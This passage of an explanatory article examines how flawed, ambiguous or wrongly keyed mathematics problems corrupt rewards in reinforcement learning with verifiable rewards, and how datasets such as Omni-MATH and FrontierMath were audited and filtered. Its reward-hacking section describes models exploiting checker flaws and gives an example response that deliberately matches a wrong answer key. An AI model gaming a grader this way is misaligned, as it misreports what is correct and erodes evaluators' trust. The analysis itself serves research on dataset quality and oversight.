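# Flawed, ambiguous and multiple-answer problems in mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning

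## How a mathematics answer becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results software can check. In mathematics, the training data is a large set of problems, each with a stored final answer. The model attempts every problem several times. A program compares each attempt's final answer with the stored one, and the model receives a reward if they match. Training then makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. The usual setup does not check the reasoning behind the answer.

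The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. The recipe replaced the reward model used in earlier practice, a neural network that scores responses by predicting human preferences, with a simple test of correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. During training, the paper's DeepSeek-R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

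The stored answer is also called the reference answer, answer key or gold answer. The checker, or verifier, is the software that extracts the final answer from a response and decides whether it matches the stored answer. The problem, the stored answer and the checker can each be wrong.

### One problem through the loop

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) includes this example problem. Tom has three identical yellow marbles and one each in red, green and blue. How many different groups of two can he choose? Two yellow marbles make one group and two marbles of different colours make six more, so the reference answer is 7.

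Training on this problem goes as follows.

1. The model receives the statement and produces a batch of responses. Sampling is random, so the responses differ. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 16 per question.
2. The checker extracts the final answer from each response. The instructions usually ask the model to put it inside a LaTeX box command, a convention that Hendrycks and colleagues used so that a program could find the answer at the end of a long solution.
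3. The checker compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. A rule-based checker does this by comparing strings, numbers or algebraic expressions; a model-based checker asks another language model whether the two answers agree.
4. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

Suppose there are sixteen responses. Four box 7, nine box 6 because they leave out the yellow pair, and three box 15 because they count the yellow marbles as distinct. The four that box 7 get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. A response that reached 7 through muddled reasoning would also get 1. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem when solutions are labelled by final answer alone.

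Reward schemes vary in their details. Tulu 3 gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and DeepSeek-R1 adds a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. But these schemes all rely on an assumption that Hendrycks and colleagues stated for their own dataset, that each problem has one answer once its notation is standardized. Hendrycks and colleagues worked to make this true by setting rules for writing fractions, ordering the terms of polynomials and ignoring units. The assumption is much stronger for problems scraped from the web.

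### Comparing responses within a group

A reward of 1 does not yet determine how strongly training should favour a response. Many RLVR systems settle this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model supplying the scores. GRPO takes the $G$ responses to one problem, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives response $i$ the advantage

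$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the response, and a negative one lowers it. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model.

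For Tom's marbles, four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0 give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each response that boxed 7 gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in dividing by the number of responses to calculate the standard deviation. Dividing by one fewer, the other common convention, would give +1.68 and −0.56. *OR Else* (2026) lists the standard-deviation convention, group size, and reward diversity among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.

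Only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages. If all sixteen responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so DAPO drops such groups and samples more. A problem with a wrong reference answer that no response ever matches therefore wastes computation but does little other harm.

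*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that when nearly all responses in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow in magnitude. In a group of sixteen, a single rewarded response gets +3.87, and a single unrewarded response gets −3.87. So if fifteen responses box the correct answer, 7, and the sixteenth also reaches 7 but writes it in a form the checker cannot parse, that correct response receives the largest penalty the formula can give in a group of that size.

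### Two errors and five faults

That penalty is a false rejection, a correct answer that gets no reward. The opposite error is a false acceptance, a wrong answer that gets the reward. Much of the literature calls these false negatives and false positives, respectively. Gupta and Joshi define the false rejection rate as the probability of no reward given a correct response, and the false acceptance rate as the probability of a reward given an incorrect one. They add that the designer chooses what counts as "correct". Someone who wants to reward valid reasoning would count a 7 reached by luck as a false acceptance. Here, "correct" means that the final answer is correct, since that is what mathematics checkers test.

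Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace bad rewards to two places, the reference answer and the checker that compares against it. The statement of the problem is a third. Five faults cover most of what goes wrong, and each has a version with Tom's marbles:

- Wrong reference answer: the dataset stores 6, because the author of the solution forgot the yellow pair.
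- Unanswerable problem: the statement asks about "the marbles in the picture", and whoever built the dataset kept only the text.
- Ambiguous problem: the statement omits the word "identical", so 7 and 15 are both reasonable.
- Incomplete reference answer: Tom can choose seven different groups, and the question asks how many yellow marbles he might have. The dataset stores 3, although 2 works too, and so does any larger number.
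- Correct answer in an unrecognised form: the response boxes the word "seven", and the checker accepts only the digit.

Any of the faults except the last makes an item flawed, meaning that its statement or reference answer prevents it from reliably rewarding correct work. When a response boxes "seven", the item is sound and the checker is at fault. Zhu and Kang regard checker errors as engineering problems that can often be fixed, and errors in the reference answers as the lasting bottleneck. They seem right about the kind of work involved, but a dataset builder who cannot tell which kind of error caused a rejection does not know what to fix.

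These faults also cause different reward errors. A wrong reference answer causes both false rejections and false acceptances, since the correct answer, 7, earns nothing and the wrong answer, 6, earns the reward. An incomplete reference answer or an unrecognised form causes only false rejections. For an ambiguous problem, the reward depends on which reading the reference answer is based on, so a response that is correct under the other reading earns nothing. The unanswerable problem does not fit the definitions as well. No number is correct, so any rewarded number is a false acceptance, and the best available response, that the picture is missing, earns nothing.

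### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward through a fault in the checker or the task without doing the intended task. Most sources define it over a whole training run instead of a single response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a model raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses a weaker definition, in which the model exploits flaws in verification to gain more reward without getting better at the intended task. DeepSeek-R1's developers chose rule-based rewards for mathematics partly because they had observed that neural reward models are prone to hacking during large-scale training. Rule-based rewards make hacking harder but don't prevent it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, cite a case from inductive reasoning, in which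 a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule, and the checker accepted this because it tested only the labels.

Moya and colleagues split accepted responses into correct ones and accepted errors. Expected reward is the sum of the two probabilities, and training raises that sum however it is divided. For example, a checker might accept 60 of every 100 responses early in training, 55 of them correct and 5 wrong, and later accept 70, with 50 correct and 20 wrong. Reward has then risen even though the model gives fewer correct answers. In their analysis, this happens whenever the correctness lost because errors make up a larger share of accepted responses exceeds the correctness gained because more responses are accepted.

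Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, which holds the prompts, responses, verdicts and everything computable from them, cannot reveal whether some accepted answers are wrong. If the checker would give the same verdicts whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, training would run identically and leave the same record in both cases, so no monitor using only that record could distinguish them. The proof assumes a checker that never rejects a correct answer, so it does not cover false rejections. Distinguishing the cases requires outside information, which Moya and colleagues supply through audits that reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. For a mathematics dataset, an audit can be as simple as having someone competent work the problem again.

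The same limit applies to judging a single response. Suppose the marble problem, with 6 as its wrong reference answer, gets three responses. The first omits the yellow pair, boxes 6 and gets 1. The second counts correctly, boxes 7 and gets 0. The third counts correctly but notes that answer keys for this sort of question tend to overlook the yellow pair, so it boxes 6 and gets 1. An honest mistake and a deliberate match to the key get the same score, so a high score from a faulty reward need not show dishonesty. The only straightforward correct answer gets the lowest score, so a low score need not show error.

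Telling the two rewarded responses apart requires reading their reasoning. The last one contains grader-reasoning, which is explicit reasoning about what the grader will accept, as distinct from what is correct or what the problem asks for. Reading the reasoning does not settle every case, though. If the problem statement omits "identical" and a response offers both 7 and 15, that could be a fair reply to an ambiguous question or an attempt to match whichever number the dataset stores.

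### The datasets

A flawed problem affects what a model learns if it is in the training set, and distorts the model's score if it is in the test set. Seven datasets come up repeatedly.

- GSM8K, for training and testing: about 8,500 grade-school word problems by human writers, which Cobbe and colleagues divided into 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing.
- MATH, for training and testing: 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 of them for training and 5,000 for testing. A smaller selection, MATH-500, is a common test.
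- NuminaMath, a source for training sets: Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, count 859,000 items in one version and 896,000 in a later one, and class it as raw material that other datasets draw on.
- DeepScaleR, for training: about 40,000 problems with answers, which according to FriendliAI's *DeepScaleR Overview* come from AIME, its sister competition AMC, Omni-MATH and a dataset named Still.
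- DAPO-Math-17k, for training: 17,000 problems from the web and official competition pages, each with a whole number as its answer.
- Omni-MATH, for testing: 4,428 olympiad-level problems, which *Omni-MATH* (2024) presents as a benchmark.
- FrontierMath, for testing: several hundred unpublished problems, from undergraduate level up to research mathematics in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Models hand in their answers through a submission tool, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected release.

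Answers on the web come as formulas, fractions and expressions, which rules parse badly, so DAPO-Math-17k's developers had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. Where the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the new question is $a+b+c$. This removes most disputes about form, but careless rewriting can create a new ambiguity. For example, $1+\sqrt{2}$ also equals $(2+\sqrt{8})/2$, so $a+b+c$ is 4 in one notation and 12 in the other unless the question requires lowest terms.

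Training and test sets are also less separate than the list suggests. Huang and colleagues traced 1.45 million training items and attributed over 99.7% of them to 20 original sources. Most of the datasets were variants of the same upstream material, so one wrong answer in a source like NuminaMath can reappear in several training sets. Training data also includes test problems. Omni-MATH, built as a benchmark, is part of DeepScaleR's training data, and across all the datasets the team found 36,148 items that matched problems from common mathematics tests.

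## What audits have found in mathematics test and training sets

Published counts of flawed mathematics problems range from about 1 in 20 to more than 4 in 10, and both figures are for the same test. Much of the spread comes from differences in which problems people checked, what they checked them against, and what they counted as an error. The most detailed counts come from test sets, which are small enough for someone to read in full.

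### GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K and MATH were the usual benchmarks until models could solve nearly all of their problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that the top models score above 90% on both, and *Omni-MATH* reports a score of 94.8% on MATH for OpenAI's o1. At that level, a few wrong reference answers matter a lot. A model that scores 94.8% on MATH's 5,000 test problems misses 260 of them. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, to take a hypothetical rate, those 100 problems could account for 38% of the misses, and a gap of a point or two between models might reflect only how each happened to do on those problems.

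Researchers already knew that established tests contain errors. In 2022 Edwin Chen reported errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a popular non-mathematical test of language models. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) cites his audit and calls ambiguous and unsolvable items a widespread issue, citing a 2025 paper on benchmark reliability by Joshua Vendrow and colleagues.

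Harder tests have largely replaced GSM8K and MATH. Ballon and colleagues describe both datasets as saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise, and say that this prompted tests such as FrontierMath. Harder problems widen the gaps between models' scores again, but far fewer people can check those problems.

### Omni-MATH: faithful copies and solvable problems

The 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH were checked in different ways depending on their source. The original team took 3,242 problems from contest pages, 298 from the Art of Problem Solving wiki and 888 from the same website's forum. The contest pages and the wiki have official or recognised solutions, so annotators mainly checked that the text matched the source. Forum solutions come from users and may be wrong, so the team discarded problems with fewer than three scraped answers and problems whose answers disagreed. For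 each of the 1,100 remaining candidates, two annotators then checked whether the most frequent forum answer matched the stored one.

*Omni-MATH* reports 92.7% accuracy from this cross-check. After dropping the inconsistent cases, the team manually checked a sample of 150 entries and found 97.3% accuracy, which implies four bad entries. This figure seems to cover only the 888 forum problems, since the passage is about them. With a sample of 150, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

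Ballon and colleagues examined whether a reader could solve each Omni-MATH problem from the text given and whether a checker could verify the result against a stored answer. One PhD-level mathematician read every problem statement twice, repaired broken LaTeX, restored missing figures and multiple-choice options where the original contest paper was available, and tagged problems that still did not suit automatic checking. The revised dataset, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems (14.6%) and tags on 247 (5.6%). The description of the edits includes tagging, so the 647 appear to include the 247, which would leave about 400 problems that needed only a repair.

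The tags show what the first check let through:

- 115 problems ask for a proof, while the reference answer is a phrase such as "Proven".
- 61 had an image in the original competition.
- 54 ask for an estimate, which the contest scored by closeness and a checker compares with the exact value.
- 25 are degenerate, for instance empty, duplicated or containing their own solution.

Some problems have more than one tag. In other cases, parts a, b and c of one contest question had become separate entries, leaving b and c without the information they needed.

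The 97.3% and 5.6% figures are compatible because a geometry problem can be copied accurately but be impossible to solve without its missing diagram. Neither check involved solving the problems again. Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers because they had no ground truth for proofs and some of the hardest problems.

The team still found some wrong reference answers while comparing two model-based checkers, Omni-Judge, which the original team trained for this dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Both graded five models' answers to the 4,181 untagged problems. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians reviewed 100 of those disagreements. The mathematicians traced 14 to errors in the dataset. Eleven problems had a wrong or incomplete reference answer, and three had an ill-posed statement whose ambiguity became clear only when the mathematicians tried to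 solve the problem.

Excluding those 14, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the sampled disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Disagreements made up only 8% of the answers, so if the sample is typical, these errors affected roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers. *Omni-MATH* had reported 86% agreement between Omni-Judge and human graders, so an error rate of that size was to be expected.

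The choice of checker changed the results. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini graded the answers, but not when Omni-Judge did. On the hardest quarter of the problems, one model's measured accuracy differed by 12 percentage points between the two checkers. Anyone who audits a dataset by looking at the answers a checker rejects will therefore find many checker errors along with the dataset errors.

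On 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed by hand that the text didn't contain it. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. A stronger checker doesn't help much when the reference answer is a number that can't be derived from the text.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath's problems received much more expert attention from the start. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first release, and other experts reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu and colleagues also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, and these found errors that needed correction in about 1 in 20 problems. They compared this rate with those of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images.

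Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the estimated error rate at FrontierMath's original release was 7%. Errors include fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or verification script. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

The post used the estimate to judge how many problems were beyond the models of the time. Across all of Epoch AI's accumulated runs, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once, and the post estimated that this share would stay below 70% with further runs. It then allowed a cautious 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models. If the true share of faulty problems was several times larger, some of that 20% probably went unsolved because the problems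 were faulty.

At first, Epoch AI corrected problems individually. In January 2026 it reported that faults in two Tier 4 problems had affected earlier scores, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could re-grade the saved answers.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but had not finished checking them by hand. On 12 June it released a corrected version. It had corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%).

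The final count after human review was 147 faulty problems, about 30 more than the third of 350 (about 117) that the machine had flagged, although review might be expected to shorten such a list. The two counts may use different thresholds. The May notice refers to fatal errors, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors in the final count "small but critical". An error can easily be both, like the missing word "identical" in the ambiguous version of Tom's marbles. Most of the faults were repairable, since Epoch AI kept 135 of the 147 problems.

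Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board after the revision, while model rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the corrected version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports an earlier record on the uncorrected version, set by GPT-5.4 Pro with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The difference between the two models' scores reflects both Claude Fable 5's stronger mathematical ability and the corrected answer key.

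The stable rankings are reassuring for anyone who used the old version to compare models, but less helpful to anyone who read the scores as the share of research mathematics that models could do. Errors may remain even after a large revision, although the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed nothing after June as of the page's access date, 17 November.

### The Leipzig benchmark: authors' answers against models' answers

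*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project and shows in more detail how errors come to light. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, most of them during a three-day workshop. A contributor first entered a question and its answer, and five models then attempted the question. The contributor could continue only if at most three models gave the stored answer. The next step was to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer.

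The rule about three models was meant to exclude easy questions, but such a rule also lets through questions with wrong reference answers. These questions look difficult because a model that solves them correctly doesn't match the reference. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, 5 of them with wrong reference answers that no model gives, and the rule rejects 40 of the 95 sound ones. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to 8.3%, or 5 of the remaining 60.

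The Leipzig group then reviewed its questions several times. Contributors could see one another's questions and the models' answers, and their discussions led to corrections, some of them major. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 potential mathematical issues. The authors revised 12 question statements, mostly in minor ways, and the project dropped 3 questions. During the later evaluation rounds, the authors corrected 4 more answers. GPT-5.5 Pro had already given the corrected answer in 3 of those cases, and in the fourth its answer matched neither the original nor the corrected one.

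The model's record of three out of four covers only the disagreements in which the author turned out to be wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro made three attempts at each question, 300 in all, of which 237 were correct and 63 wrong when graded against the corrected answers. A strong model's disagreement was therefore a good reason for an author to recheck an answer, but not to replace it without checking.

For 99 of the 100 questions, at least one model had produced the stored answer by the end of September 2026. Stump and colleagues had asked for answers that nobody could guess, so a match is decent evidence that the stored answer is right. The evidence is weaker for the several questions that turned out to have only a handful of possible answers, and for the three whose stored answers they had changed to match a model's.

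### Training sets

Reading a training set of 103,000 problems at ten minutes each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, so builders filter automatically instead. The filtering figures they publish are easy to mistake for error rates.

*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 103,000 problems. Of these, 8,000 came from an existing dataset and 95,000 were filtered from about 2,869,000 raw questions, mostly taken from discussions on the website Math StackExchange. The filters removed about 97% of the raw questions because they resembled test problems, were rated as too easy by GPT-4o, or lacked a consistently verifiable answer. This removal rate therefore doesn't show how many of the raw questions had wrong answers, or how many of the remaining ones do.

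Only the last filter bears on correctness. He et al. kept a problem only if several solutions by DeepSeek-R1 confirmed its final answer. This catches many errors, but solutions from one model can share a mistake. Of the sixteen imaginary responses to the marble problem, nine gave 6 and only four gave the correct answer, 7. If a builder draws three independent responses at those rates, the chance that all three give 6 is 17.8%, and the chance that all three give 7 is 1.6%. A filter that keeps the problem when all three agree would therefore mostly confirm the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 would solve the marble problem correctly, but the dataset consists largely of problems that GPT-4o rated as difficult, on which DeepSeek-R1 may make mistakes.

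Huang and colleagues traced training sets back to their sources, and their quality score includes the share of problems that have the same answer wherever they appear. Conflicting answers in different datasets suggest that one copy may be wrong, but answers may match only because one dataset copied the other.

They rank DAPO-Math-17k above DeepScaleR and DeepMath-103K by how well models performed after training on decontaminated versions of each, so the ranking isn't an audit of correctness either. They also label individual problems by whether a model solves them before and after training. A problem that the model fails both times could be too hard, or it could have a reference answer that no correct solution would match.

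None of the audits of test sets gives an error rate for NuminaMath, DeepScaleR, DAPO-Math-17k or Big-Math, another large open collection of training problems. Zhu and Kang re-checked labels in DeepScaleR while studying how wrong answers affect training. Some of the test-set findings also apply directly to DeepScaleR, because it includes problems from Omni-MATH. Unless its builders filtered them out, it also has proof problems whose stored answer is "Proven" and geometry problems without their diagrams.

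FrontierMath's 42% figure should not carry over in the same way to scraped competition problems. Its problems are original research-level questions that few people had seen, whereas an old competition problem has usually had many solvers and often has an official solution. The greater danger for scraped problems may be errors introduced during copying.

### Why the figures have no common scale

The counts differ in what their makers examined and in what they recorded.

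| Source | Items examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, FrontierMath | Random subsample | Errors needing correction | About 1 in 20 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Fatal errors flagged with AI help | About a third |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | All 350 FrontierMath problems | Problems corrected or removed | 147 (42%) |
| *Omni-MATH* | 150 entries, apparently from the forum | Accurate entries | 97.3% |
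| Ballon and colleagues, statements | All 4,428 Omni-MATH problems | Edits of any kind | 647 (14.6%) |
| Ballon and colleagues, disagreements | 100 of 338 checker disagreements | Faulty answers or statements | 14 |
| Stump and colleagues, review | All Leipzig submissions | Potential issues flagged by a model | 16 |
| Stump and colleagues, later rounds | 100 Leipzig questions | Further answers corrected | 4 |
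| He and colleagues | 2,869,000 raw questions | Questions left after filtering | 95,000 |

An edited problem did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Many of the 647 edits in Omni-MATH-2 fixed LaTeX that would not compile, though a model might well have read it without difficulty. The dataset's 14.6% edit rate is not directly comparable with FrontierMath's 42%, because the 14.6% includes cosmetic repairs and leaves out nearly all wrong reference answers.

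At the rate of 14 errors per 100 disagreements, all 338 disagreements would include about 47 problems with errors, or 1.1% of the 4,181. This is not the dataset's error rate, because the sample probably misses many of the simplest errors, such as a 6 where there should be a 7. When the reference answer is plainly wrong and GPT-5 answers correctly, both checkers usually reject GPT-5's answer, so they agree and the problem never enters the sample. Disagreements arise more often when the two answers are hard to compare.

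People preparing data for RLVR mostly want to know how many problems would lead a grader to reject a correct answer or reward a wrong one. FrontierMath's final count comes closest to measuring this, because Epoch AI described the errors as critical. Even that count may include ambiguous problems that were corrected to rule out a reading few solvers would have chosen.

### Why error rates look higher as models improve

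Early reviewers of FrontierMath much more likely missed most of the errors than the problems added later were worse, unless the 2026 review also applied a stricter standard. According to Epoch AI, a version from November 2024 had 180 problems. If 5% of those were faulty, that is 9 problems, and the other 138 faulty ones would have to be among the 170 added later, which would give the newer problems an error rate of 81%.

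Reviewers could easily have missed these errors. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours, and a reviewer who finds the author's solution plausible has not solved the problem independently. A model that can solve the problem provides a second answer with little effort, and when that answer differs from the stored one, the reviewer has a specific discrepancy to investigate. A weak model's wrong answers also differ from the stored one, but there are too many to investigate.

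This can be put in numbers. Let $e$ be the share of flawed items and $a$ the model's accuracy on sound ones, and assume that correct work never matches a flawed item's stored answer. Of all the model's mismatches, the share that comes from flawed items is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

If 5% of a test's items are flawed and a model solves 30% of the sound ones, about 7% of the mismatches between its answers and the answer key are on flawed items. That share rises to 34% for a model that solves 90% of the sound items, and to 84% for one that solves 99%. An auditor who checks every mismatch from the weakest model will spend most of the time confirming that the model was wrong, and may well give up before reaching the flawed items.

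So part of the rise in reported rates comes from better detection, and an old, low estimate deserves less trust than a recent one. But other datasets may not have rates as high as 42%. Strong models attempted the Leipzig questions from the start, and only four more answers needed correcting after the main review.

### The ceiling for a perfect solver

The old version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 serves to show what flawed items do to a score. Of its 300 problems, 172 were sound and 128 had errors. Imagine a perfect solver, which always gives the correct answer to the problem its author had in mind. It gets all 172 sound problems. On the flawed ones it scores only when the stored answer happens to be right despite the error, for example because the fault was an ambiguity and the author's answer fits the intended reading. If $q$ is the share of flawed problems where that happens, the perfect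 solver's score is

$$\frac{172 + 128q}{300}$$

The score is 57.3% if $q = 0$ and 78.7% if $q = 0.5$. The true value of $q$ depends on how many errors were in the answer key and how many were in the wording, and the totals do not give this breakdown.

Flawed items also narrow the gap between models' scores. A second solver that gets 90% of the sound problems right would score 51.6% at $q = 0$, so a real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5.7. The two solvers stay in the same order, which is consistent with the similar rankings Epoch AI found before and after its revision.

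The figure of 57.3% is close to the 57% of private problems that models had solved at least once by October 2025. The two numbers alone do not show that the unsolved problems were the faulty ones, or that models had already solved every solvable problem. Some of the problems counted as solved may be among those that Epoch AI later corrected.

A score above the ceiling would be more informative. If $q$ were 0, a model could score 70% only by matching wrong reference answers on at least 38 problems. It might do that by making the same mistakes as the author, or by having seen the answer key.

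## How to find flawed items and decide what to do with them

Checks for flawed items find different flaws and take different amounts of work, so people who clean a dataset usually combine several and start with those that take the least. They first screen out unsuitable problems by rule, then compare each reference answer with repeated solutions from strong models, and then look for unusual patterns in which models get an item right. People then review the flagged items and, finally, check a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many errors remain.

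### Screening by rule

Simple rules can remove problems that a final-answer checker can't grade. For *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia built a training set from DeepScaleR and NuminaMath. They excluded proofs, questions with several parts, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, references to figures, non-English text, very short prompts and very long answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar rules, plus one that excludes answers that SymPy, a common algebra library, can't parse.

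*MATH-Beyond* (2025) goes further and keeps only problems with whole-number answers, partly to avoid problems with several valid answers. This only sometimes works. The question asking how many yellow marbles Tom might have, for example, has several whole-number answers.

Such rules would catch an Omni-MATH problem whose stored answer is "Proven". They would miss a geometry problem that depends on a diagram without mentioning it, or a problem whose conditions contradict each other. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) therefore recommends checking the statement itself before checking any answer. A model can do this, but not very reliably. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge 4,000 synthetic questions, half of them flawed. The best accuracy was about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o1 accepted a geometry problem that gave an angle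 as "30° or 45°", although the other conditions determined the angle and contradicted that clause. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better.

One advantage of asking a model to find a flaw rather than solve the problem is that hard problems aren't discarded. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025) had four models judge each definition or proof three times and kept those with at least 8 favourable verdicts out of 12. A model that couldn't follow a proof found nothing wrong with it and passed it, but a flawed proof can pass for the same reason.

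### Comparing the reference answer with repeated solutions

The next step is to have a strong model solve each problem several times and compare its answers with the stored answer. Dataset builders differ in how much agreement they require.

Some pipelines keep a problem if a single attempt matches the reference answer. In the pipeline described in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), each question gets one attempt, and about 80% pass. The others get four more attempts and, if none of those matches, another sixteen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, allow eight attempts and drop a problem if all eight fail. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) applied a one-match rule to 815,300 problems that a small model had failed, and 459,600 remained. The 355,700 removed problems included both flawed ones and ones that were just too hard for the solver, and the rule cannot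 separate them.

Chen and colleagues used a majority vote to filter NuminaMath, which contains many errors from scanning and from parsing web pages. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each question up to eight times, and the team kept the question only if the majority answer matched the reference answer. When people inspected questions that DeepSeek-R1 consistently failed, they often found ambiguity or scanning errors, and the team discarded all the questions in this group. After further filtering for difficulty, about 49,000 problems remained.

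The two rules lead to different mistakes. The table below gives the chance that an item stays in the dataset, assuming that each attempt independently matches the reference answer at the rate shown. The one-match rule keeps an item if at least one of 21 attempts matches, the number of attempts used in *Aryabhata 2*, and the majority rule keeps it if at least five of eight match.

| Item | Match rate per attempt | One match in 21 | Five matches in 8 |
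|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, correct reference answer | 30% | 99.9% | 5.8% |
| Wrong reference answer, rare mistake | 5% | 66% | 0.002% |
| Wrong reference answer, common mistake | 56% | over 99.9% | 51% |

The majority rule removes nearly all of the rare mistakes, but also most of the hard problems. The one-match rule keeps the hard problems but lets most of the wrong answers through. The last row uses the rate at which the imaginary responses to the problem about Tom's marbles gave 6, and neither rule works well at that rate.

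A solver's disagreement with the reference answer is more informative when its attempts agree with one another. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes a filter that removes a problem when most of 16 samples give the same answer and that answer contradicts the reference. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a similar test but sends the suspicious items to human experts. Expert review costs more, but it is the better choice for problems that models tend to get wrong. If the dataset correctly stores 7 for Tom's marbles and most samples give 6, the automatic filter deletes a sound problem.

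*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and six of those questions had either a wrong key or more than one correct option. All 37 models failed 160 questions, but most of those had a correct key. Near-unanimous agreement on an answer other than the key is therefore much stronger evidence of a flawed item than the fact that every model failed it.

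Using several models instead of one helps less than it might seem, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models may agree on wrong answers less often in mathematics, because open-ended questions allow more different wrong answers. But many solvers will still make a slip like leaving out the yellow pair.

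### Statistical flags

Another way to find suspicious items is to look at which models get them right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score sums up its ability. They prove that this leads to the Rasch model, a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

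$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the item's difficulty. Since the probability rises with ability on every item, models that get one item right should also tend to get the others right. An item that breaks this pattern may be flawed.

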